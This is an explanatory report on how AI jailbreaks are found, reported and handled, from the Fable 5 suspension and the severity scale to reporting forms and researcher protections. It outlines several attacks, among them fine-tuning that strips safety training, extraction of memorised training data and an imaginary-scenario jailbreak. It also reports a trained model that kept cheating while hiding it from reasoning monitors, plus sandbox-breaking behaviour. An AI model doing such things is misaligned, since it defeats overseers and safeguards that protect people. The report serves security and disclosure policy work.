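After the models returned, Anthropic published a list that helps explain the disagreement. It divides requests into prohibited uses (such as writing ransomware), high-risk uses, low-risk uses and benign uses. Repairing simple or known flaws is benign, and the classifiers are not meant to block it. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, but the classifiers block many of these requests as a precaution. Writing exploits is high-risk, and the classifiers are meant to block it.

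Amazon's report seems to have contained all three. Moussouris mentions only tests of repairs, but a script can test a repair by attempting the attack, so she and Anthropic may be describing the same code. If so, the safeguards let through one thing they were supposed to stop, although almost any other model would have supplied it.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The letter gives Moussouris limited support because, as she acknowledged, her colleagues had not read the report. They could judge what AI models can generally do, but not what Amazon had found. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer may have made matters worse. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", although she sits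 on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the controls.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and by Tuesday the first talks had ended without agreement. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency disagreed and asked for more. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July after 19 days offline.

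The main change was a new safety classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. That figure covers one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a variation designed to get past it. The change also increased false positives in routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without giving a figure.

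Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's account that CAISI rejected the first round of changes. Neither account is a public statement by CAISI.

Moussouris had warned in June that any attempt at a fix would make the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that this had happened. She had also said the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". She was partly right, although Anthropic's figure of 99 per cent appears to refute her. The classifier blocks some ordinary repair work along with the request, because an attacker and a defender can use the same words.

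Amazon's report clearly determined what Anthropic changed. The classifier targets the behaviour that the researchers described, and it was ready within three weeks. It is much less clear whether the report would have changed anything by itself. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* it objected to the recall of a widely used model over "a narrow potential jailbreak". With its newest models switched off, it had little choice but to satisfy the officials. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. If Amazon had told only Anthropic, the company might have recorded a borderline case and left the classifier unchanged.

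### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed test of whether Amazon's finding was serious. Anthropic gave this as its reason for drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
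|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
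| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It took months of specialist work and the finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, as IT Brief New Zealand also describes. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think it is too low for the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

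One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak got a model to find Log4Shell today, it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain would be zero. The same jailbreak would have scored higher in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, because it would have let attackers do something they otherwise couldn't.

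By this standard, the finding that took Fable 5 offline would probably have scored at or near CJS-0, since Anthropic's tests suggest that it gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in a low score. But Amazon, which reported the finding, helped with the framework, and the principle is reasonable because blocking one route to something freely available elsewhere doesn't protect anyone.

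The draft's weak point is that assessors score only what a researcher has demonstrated, so someone who stops after a few easy examples gets a zero, even if the technique would also work on much harder ones. To show that the technique is a serious threat, the researcher would have to produce something dangerous, which responsible testers try to avoid. The draft also does not settle whether developers or someone else should do the scoring.

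The idea of rating jailbreaks by severity has spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. It rates jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, much as the CJS draft does. The CJS draft is easier to see as a lasting effect of the June episode than the classifier is, because Anthropic said it wrote the scale in response to the dispute, and the government did not need one to lift its controls.

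At the same time, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and staff its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Looser filters for biology

Blocking too much is also a weakness in a safeguard, and users usually find it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could substantially help someone developing a biological weapon, and that Anthropic had not yet trained a classifier to separate such requests from ordinary ones. The broad block let the company release the model weeks or months earlier.

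On 7 August 2026 Anthropic loosened the classifier that diverts biology requests to a weaker model. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85 per cent. The stronger model can now answer patients' questions about lab results and students' questions about cells, but questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model.

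Public ridicule may have sped this up. Security workers joked on launch day about Fable 5's refusals, and Moussouris mocked a biology filter that flagged a question about flatulent bees. But Anthropic says it knew from the start that the filter was too broad and chose to refine it after launch, so the complaints probably affected the timing more than the decision.

The 85 per cent figure shows that the filter blocks less, but not that it is still as hard to bypass. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but only fresh attacks could test its resistance to jailbreaks. FAR.AI's leaderboard recorded no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it appeared in July and so describes the earlier, stricter filter. The same question arises with Fable 5.2, the November version. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less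 sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic again says that its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

### Two disclosures to OpenAI

Researchers reported flaws in OpenAI's fine-tuning service to the company in 2023. That August, OpenAI had begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the service in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of harmful requests it fully complied with from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

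OpenAI already screened customers' training data for harmful material, so it could in principle have caught those examples. But ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful and only taught the model to be completely obedient, worked almost as well. Fine-tuning on a popular collection of ordinary instructions, with no bad intent, raised the rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. No filter on the training data could reliably prevent this, because the data was harmless.

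The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them in October 2023, and OpenAI kept the service open. When it extended fine-tuning to GPT-4o in August 2024, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models and monitored how people used them. These tests fit the study's finding well, since testing the finished model can catch damage that inspecting the data would miss. The study probably contributed to these measures, but it is impossible to say how much, because ten months had passed, OpenAI did not credit the study, and other researchers had meanwhile broken the same service in other ways.

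In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report that an odd but simple kind of request made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output passages it had memorised in training, some with people's contact details. The researchers, several of whom later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, extracted more than 10,000 such passages for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later, as is customary in software security.

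Within a week of publication, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to answer such requests with a warning that they might violate OpenAI's terms. Because the warning targeted that one kind of request, it was very likely a response to the paper, or to the many people who tried the technique after reading about it. As with the classifier for Fable 5, OpenAI blocked the reported technique but did not fix its cause. The researchers had already pointed out that stopping a particular request is easy but leaves the memorised text in the model. A later version of their paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, confirmed this by adding a second attack, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to recover memorised text.

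The embargo gave OpenAI time to act before the technique became public, but it could not make the company retrain the model without memorised text, which would have been far more expensive. In response to both disclosures, OpenAI did about as much as it could do cheaply.

### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

Sometimes developers can adopt the recommended change with almost no effort. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for problems such as cheating on a task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to discourage cheating by penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentioned it. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. The team advised developers not to train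 on the reasoning in this way. A few months later, researchers from several rival companies jointly published a paper urging developers to keep such reasoning useful for monitoring.

In September 2024, six months before the paper by Baker and colleagues, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model and said it would not train the model's reasoning to comply with company policies, so that staff could monitor that reasoning. The published experiments gave other companies a reason to do the same and OpenAI a reason to continue. The experiments met little resistance because developers could follow the advice by leaving this step out of training, and because company researchers had found the problem themselves.

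### The pause on new releases in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed several delays at Anthropic, which some news reports conflated. The company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted this postponement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

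Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, for which Amodei gave a different reason. He wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause will last until the classifiers improve, and it has delayed some launches. He also wrote there that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The remark that no incident was involved concerned the training delay, so it does not show whether a particular jailbreak prompted the pause on releases.

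Most of the published outside evidence, however, favoured the existing safeguards. Neither Fable 5's bounty nor the leaderboard had produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only weeks earlier and called its safeguards as strong as before. Some findings were less favourable, such as Franco's conclusion that sustained automated attacks still got through, but Anthropic is not known to have acted on that study. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was judging whether its classifiers were adequate for the models it was about to release. A filter that an attacker can bypass after a week of skilled work may be acceptable for one model but not for a successor that could do much more damage.

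Anthropic was under pressure from several directions. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that disclosed the delays, Amodei proposed new laws on AI and presented Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following them. The announcement was therefore also part of a political campaign. After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened.

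Anthropic's conduct gives the stated reason some support. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior people from the teams that build its models. That is a lot of staff to reassign just for good publicity, and it is what one would expect from a company that thought its classifiers were inadequate.

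Still, this evidence does not show that outside findings led to the pause. Amodei named no report, bounty or paper, and wrote that "we found" the classifiers inadequate, which suggests that the company discovered the problem in its own testing. Earlier attacks by outsiders may have influenced those tests, as the first bounties influenced later classifiers, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they led to the pause. Outside and internal findings are also becoming harder to tell apart, because Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with access much like an employee's. If one of them finds a serious weakness, the public may learn only that Anthropic has decided to wait.

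## How researchers report flaws and what protects them

Amazon reported its finding about Claude Fable 5 to Anthropic and the White House within days. Most people who find a jailbreak don't know anyone at the model's developer, so they have to keep it to themselves, post it online or look for a reporting form.

The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some finders hoard new jailbreaks so that AI companies cannot block them before the finders have used them. Others go public at once. After Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak on X, with screenshots to support the claim. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Screenshots are a poor way to settle such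 an argument. Readers would need the full answers to judge how dangerous they were, and nobody should publish those, but a private report can include them.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

For their paper on the FLARE-AI reporting form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Anthropic and Google each have one, and OpenAI has two. The others include CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and several AI incident databases. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and identified five problems.

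Researchers often cannot find the right channel for reporting a flaw. Many of those consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. They were also unsure what would happen to their reports or how their names would be used. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

Researchers also can't easily tell what a reporting system accepts. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme covers only three and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Reporting systems also classify harms differently, so a report prepared for one does not fit another.

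One form has 53 fields and another has seven. Longer forms help the recipient but discourage people from reporting, and even long ones can leave out important details. Developers told the team they need to know the model's exact version, how the reporter accessed it and from which country. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when a rival's model probably has the same weakness. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients say they need this information to decide what to fix first.

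The last problem is that some evidence is illegal to possess. Someone who gets child sexual abuse material while testing an image generator may commit a crime by saving it or sending it in. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this in its form.

This survey covers what recipients ask for and promise, not what they do with a report. It leaves out the many smaller companies that build products on AI. Piao and colleagues' audit of 264 vendors fills part of that gap. Besides the 36 per cent with no reporting channel, they found that only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks explicitly. Policies often excluded jailbreaks while accepting familiar problems such as unauthorised access to data.

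### From a safe-harbour campaign to FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI came out of a campaign that began with legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to give good-faith testers a safe harbour. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) followed with three broader proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct.
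- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaw, with a safe harbour for the people who report them.
- The field should build shared infrastructure that passes each report to everyone it affects.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and a first version of the infrastructure. Only developers can provide the disclosure programmes.

A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions on the form: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form refers the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. The reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

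FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' systems can read automatically. If the report names a particular model, the software suggests recipients, including the model's developer, security coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses which of them to send the file to, or downloads it and sends it privately. The software stores nothing by default.

This could save a lot of work. Someone who finds a security flaw affecting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and who also wants to tell CERT/CC, must currently fill in four forms with a total of 30 or 31 compulsory fields, many of them for the same facts. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

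CERT/CC is the most useful organisation on the list for a flaw that affects several companies, because its staff can contact all of them, arrange a shared embargo and publish a notice when it ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as sending reports directly into that process. When Zhu and colleagues launched it on 1 July 2026, they more cautiously called it a demonstration and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Two of Zhu's co-authors work at CERT, so the connection has some support there.

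Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the confusing parts. Those trials didn't test how companies respond, and a company can still ignore a well-structured report. The experts consulted included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but nobody from SpaceXAI.

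### What the leading developers accept

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave published the most detailed account of how the leading developers treat jailbreak reports. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for these reports.

| Developer and subject | Where a finder can send a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bug bounty for accepted applicants | Possible payment; non-disclosure agreement; private grading |
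| Anthropic: hacking with Fable 5 | A programme open to anyone | No payment or non-disclosure agreement; the finder agrees the date of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
| OpenAI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bug bounty for accepted applicants | Possible payment; non-disclosure agreement; private grading |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method; no promise of action |
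| SpaceXAI | A general safety email address | No stated process |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its security reporting excludes jailbreaks |

The FLARE-AI survey, by contrast, lists Anthropic as allowing public disclosure. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because the survey classed the Anthropic form it examined as a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, while the restrictive terms apply to the weapons bounty. A researcher could easily read one set of rules and find out later that the other applied.

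Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave think repairs can be much quicker. Even if Google is right, it could reasonably decline to promise a repair within 90 days and still collect the reports, since staff who spend years on a problem presumably want to know how people are getting past the current safeguards.

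Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the alternatives Google offers inside its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement. On the legal form, Google asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that filling in the form does not guarantee any action. Both are designed for complaints about a single answer, whereas someone who has found a universal jailbreak needs to explain the technique.

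### Non-disclosure agreements

Anthropic forbids participants in its bug bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks from discussing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

The companies have a serious reason for secrecy, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before anyone repairs it. An ordinary embargo would address that danger, but these agreements have no end date, so they also conceal how often outsiders succeed and how long the company takes to respond. Nor do they make clear whether a tester may report a flaw to every company it affects. For example, a tester who tells Anthropic's bounty program about a technique that works on both Claude and ChatGPT might not be allowed to tell OpenAI.

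A participant also cannot predict how the company will judge a submission, since neither developer publishes its criteria for grading them. If the company rejects the submission, the participant may get no payment and still be unable to publish. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without pay.

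Some testers probably stay away. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most comments on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one user with relevant interests wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". Forum comments cannot show how many capable people declined to apply. OpenAI could help clarify this by publishing how many applicants it accepted and how many of them signed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave use Anthropic's own cyber programme to argue that such strict terms are unnecessary. They attribute the programme's openness to outside pressure, arguing that Anthropic needed to show it handled reports well after the government forced Fable 5 offline over a hacking jailbreak. Anthropic set up the programme after that shutdown, which supports their explanation.

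But weapons and hacking also differ in ways that could justify different rules. A software company can fix a flaw that someone found with a jailbroken model's help, but nobody can withdraw a recipe for a nerve agent. Anthropic also pays for weapons jailbreaks and not for hacking ones, and may consider the tester's silence part of what it pays for. These differences justify keeping the dangerous answers secret, and perhaps the working prompts, but they don't explain why a tester isn't allowed to say that a jailbreak existed a year after it was fixed.

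### Reports that got no answer

Barton-Cooper sent the universal jailbreak for SpaceXAI's model to the safety email address that the company's bounty programme lists for such problems. The report included redacted screenshots as evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

In December 2026, a researcher complained about Anthropic's handling of two jailbreaks that worked on Claude. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article, the researcher found seven ways to jailbreak language models, including these two, and told Anthropic, which marked both as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, the researcher retried one of them, called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic did not respond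 to reports about it.

AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarises and links to an essay that Dave Kuszmar published in *IEEE Spectrum* in July. The Inception technique is much older than the essay. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described it on 25 April 2025 as a technique that uses an imaginary scenario to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Claude was among the affected services.

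If Kuszmar is right, a jailbreak that a public body had documented still worked nearly 19 months later. Anthropic may have fixed it in the models of the time and let it return in a later one, which can happen when a company trains a new model. It may also have considered the danger small. Some of the answers Kuszmar obtained from various models, such as recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, fall outside the main purpose of Anthropic's strictest classifiers, but advice on enriching uranium for weapons falls within it. Neither explanation would excuse leaving the emails unanswered. But the account comes from Kuszmar alone, and Anthropic may have records of a reply or a different test result.

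Other researchers have had a better response. Willison (2026) discusses a paper on attacks that exploit models' encrypted records of their own reasoning. According to the paper, every provider acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks then stopped working. People whose reports are ignored have more reason to write about it than people who get a reply and a fix, so these cases cannot show how often reports are ignored.

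Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to this silence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from that position. This is good evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but weak evidence of how any company handles its email, because an understaffed safety team would also leave messages unanswered.

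### The proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. Developers should let testers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a reasonable period has passed, and let them notify governments and other affected companies sooner. They should publish their grading criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. They should keep reporting channels open all year for every serious kind of harm. They should also share jailbreaks and repairs with one another, which members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to do, although nobody outside the Forum knows how much they share.

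In the longer term, the two propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and grade every submission by the same published standard. Staff would then notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, the clearing house would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund that the developers supply, and report how long each company took to fix each model.

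CERT/CC did much of what the clearing house would do when it took in Inception, a jailbreak that affected several companies, and published a notice. By Kuszmar's account, that was not enough to keep Claude protected. A coordinator cannot make a company act, and CERT/CC's notice did not commit anyone to retest each new model. The clearing house's published repair times would add some pressure, particularly if it counted a jailbreak as open again whenever the jailbreak worked on a new release.

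The plan has its own drawbacks. The clearing house would hold working jailbreaks, and Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unrepaired flaws is a target for attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports, but an organisation that grades submissions has to keep them at least temporarily. Identity checks would keep out some criminals, but also researchers who report anonymously because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. Because developers would fund the rewards, the clearing house would also need protection against a company that threatened to withdraw its money after a bad grade.

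### What a safe harbour has to cover

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer two protections to researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend their accounts for this research. Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so the proposal suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for testers, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals against suspensions.

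Testers need protection from losing access as well as from being sued. A promise not to sue is of little use to someone who loses access halfway through a study, and if a developer bans an academic's university account, colleagues may lose access too.

Existing promises often fail to cover jailbreaks because a company usually attaches its safe harbour to its security policy, which protects only the reports that policy accepts. If the chemistry company promises not to sue anyone who reports under its policy, but the policy excludes jailbreaks, the tester who got 40 forbidden answers out of its chatbot is not covered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite uncertainty about this protection as one reason researchers may not feel safe reporting at all. A developer that declares jailbreaks out of scope may therefore remove both the finder's protection and their route to the right team.

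### Laws that protect researchers

In the United States, the law that security researchers have feared most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids people to enter computers without authorisation. It is less threatening than it used to be. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break this law merely by using authorised access for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

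Federal prosecutors are therefore unlikely to use that law against someone who breaks a usage policy by sending forbidden requests from an ordinary account. But the department can change its instructions, and they do not stop a company from suing. The instructions also refer to security flaws, so a researcher who looks for racist or dangerous answers may not qualify. A banned tester who opens a new account takes a larger legal risk, because the company has withdrawn its permission, so protecting testers from bans also gives them some legal protection.

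Copyright law offers researchers less protection. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works but has an exemption for security research. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over access to their services, which an exemption would not change.

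The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers much more specific protection. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means, such as lawsuits or account bans, for the testing or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must avoid certain harms, such as misusing people's private data, and follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The procedure can delay publication by at most 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk.

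Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and xAI signed this chapter, but Meta refused. Companies that forbid bounty participants to mention even repaired jailbreaks have thus accepted a limit of about six weeks on such restrictions for another group of testers. The code protects only evaluators whom the developer selects under criteria it has published, so it does not cover an outsider who happens to find a jailbreak.

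### Laws that bind only developers

Most of the new AI laws regulate what developers tell the authorities. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 73 does not give outside researchers a right to test systems or protect them from lawsuits. FLARE-AI does not produce reports for regulators, although some organisations that receive its reports may forward them to regulators.

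California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and requires large ones to publish their safety frameworks as well. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees who work on the risk of such incidents. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither reporting requirement protects outside researchers who probe a model for flaws.

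Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find weaknesses that the company would rather not know about, and will have a contract that permits the work. The requirement does not by itself help researchers who have no such contract.

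California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, so outsiders can report to someone other than the company. However, the law defines these incidents mainly as events that have already caused serious harm, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A jailbreak that a tester has demonstrated would not normally qualify until someone else had used it to hurt people.

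## Arguments about how much to publish

A researcher who finds a way around a safeguard, and has signed no agreement to keep quiet, has to decide how much of the finding to publish. There are several options between silence and full publication.

| Choice | What outsiders learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | A finder hoards a jailbreak, or reports it under a non-disclosure agreement |
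| Existence only | That the safeguard can fail | OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 disclosed that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking |
| Results without method | How often the safeguard fails and what an attack costs | FAR.AI's public leaderboard, which leaves out the working attacks |
| Full method after an embargo | How to repeat the attack, once the developer has had time to respond | The 2023 attack that extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, which the researchers published after 90 days |
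| Full method at once | How to repeat the attack, perhaps before the developer knows about it | A jailbreaker posts a working prompt on social media |

Disclosing that a jailbreak exists can be useful even without the details. UK AISI often took only hours to develop its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, whereas none of the 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard was universal on GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had privileged access before release, so an ordinary customer might have found this harder. Still, someone who had read only the leaderboard would probably have overrated the safeguards, and OpenAI corrected that impression without publishing a working prompt.

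### The case for publishing

In June 2024, Nicholas Carlini, who took part in most of the re-evaluations of defences described earlier, wrote *Why I Attack*, an essay about his motives. Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* lists the essay in the notes to a podcast interview with him. The same month, Carlini and three researchers at ETH Zürich released *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024), a study of tools meant to stop AI models from copying an artist's style. The paper gives the main reasons for disclosing that such a tool can be broken.

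One argument for publishing weaknesses is that people act on false claims. An artist who trusts a broken protection tool may post work that they would otherwise have kept offline, leaving them worse off than if they had no tool. Reporting the weakness only to the developer doesn't warn that artist.

Another argument for publishing is that attackers may already know the weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues used ordinary image-processing techniques that were available when the tools were released, so they believe even unskilled forgers could have bypassed the tools from the start.

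Publication can also improve later defences, because researchers learn which ideas fail. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) described a defence that a leading security conference had accepted even though figures in the defence's paper showed that its inventors had tested it wrongly. The test code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. When Carlini told the inventors, they proposed an extra component to stop the attack. Without a public correction, other researchers might have spent months building on the original result.

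The first argument is the strongest reason to tell the public something, though a warning that leaves out the method would often be enough. The third is partly an argument for telling the developer, because a defence can improve without the public learning how it was broken. Anthropic, for example, improved its classifiers using attacks from bounties whose entrants could not publish them. Publication is more useful to other developers, who may be about to adopt the same idea.

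### The case for restraint

The second argument assumes that attackers would find the flaw anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that is true. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics borrowed from the same field to argue for immediate release. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too much from software security, which they considered an unusual field.

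One way to decide how much to publish is to compare how much a publication would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, whether they read research and can understand it, and how much more they would need to do harm. The help to defenders depends on whether they already knew, how many people will start work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

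Publication most helps attackers who can apply a technique but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A state intelligence service may be able to discover the technique by itself, and an incompetent criminal may be unable to use it even with instructions. Who falls in the zone depends on the form of the publication. A general description mostly helps experts who had missed the idea, while code helps people with less skill. A researcher can therefore publish the result without the code, although other people may soon write their own.

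Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group is about to publish the same thing. If every group reasons like that, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

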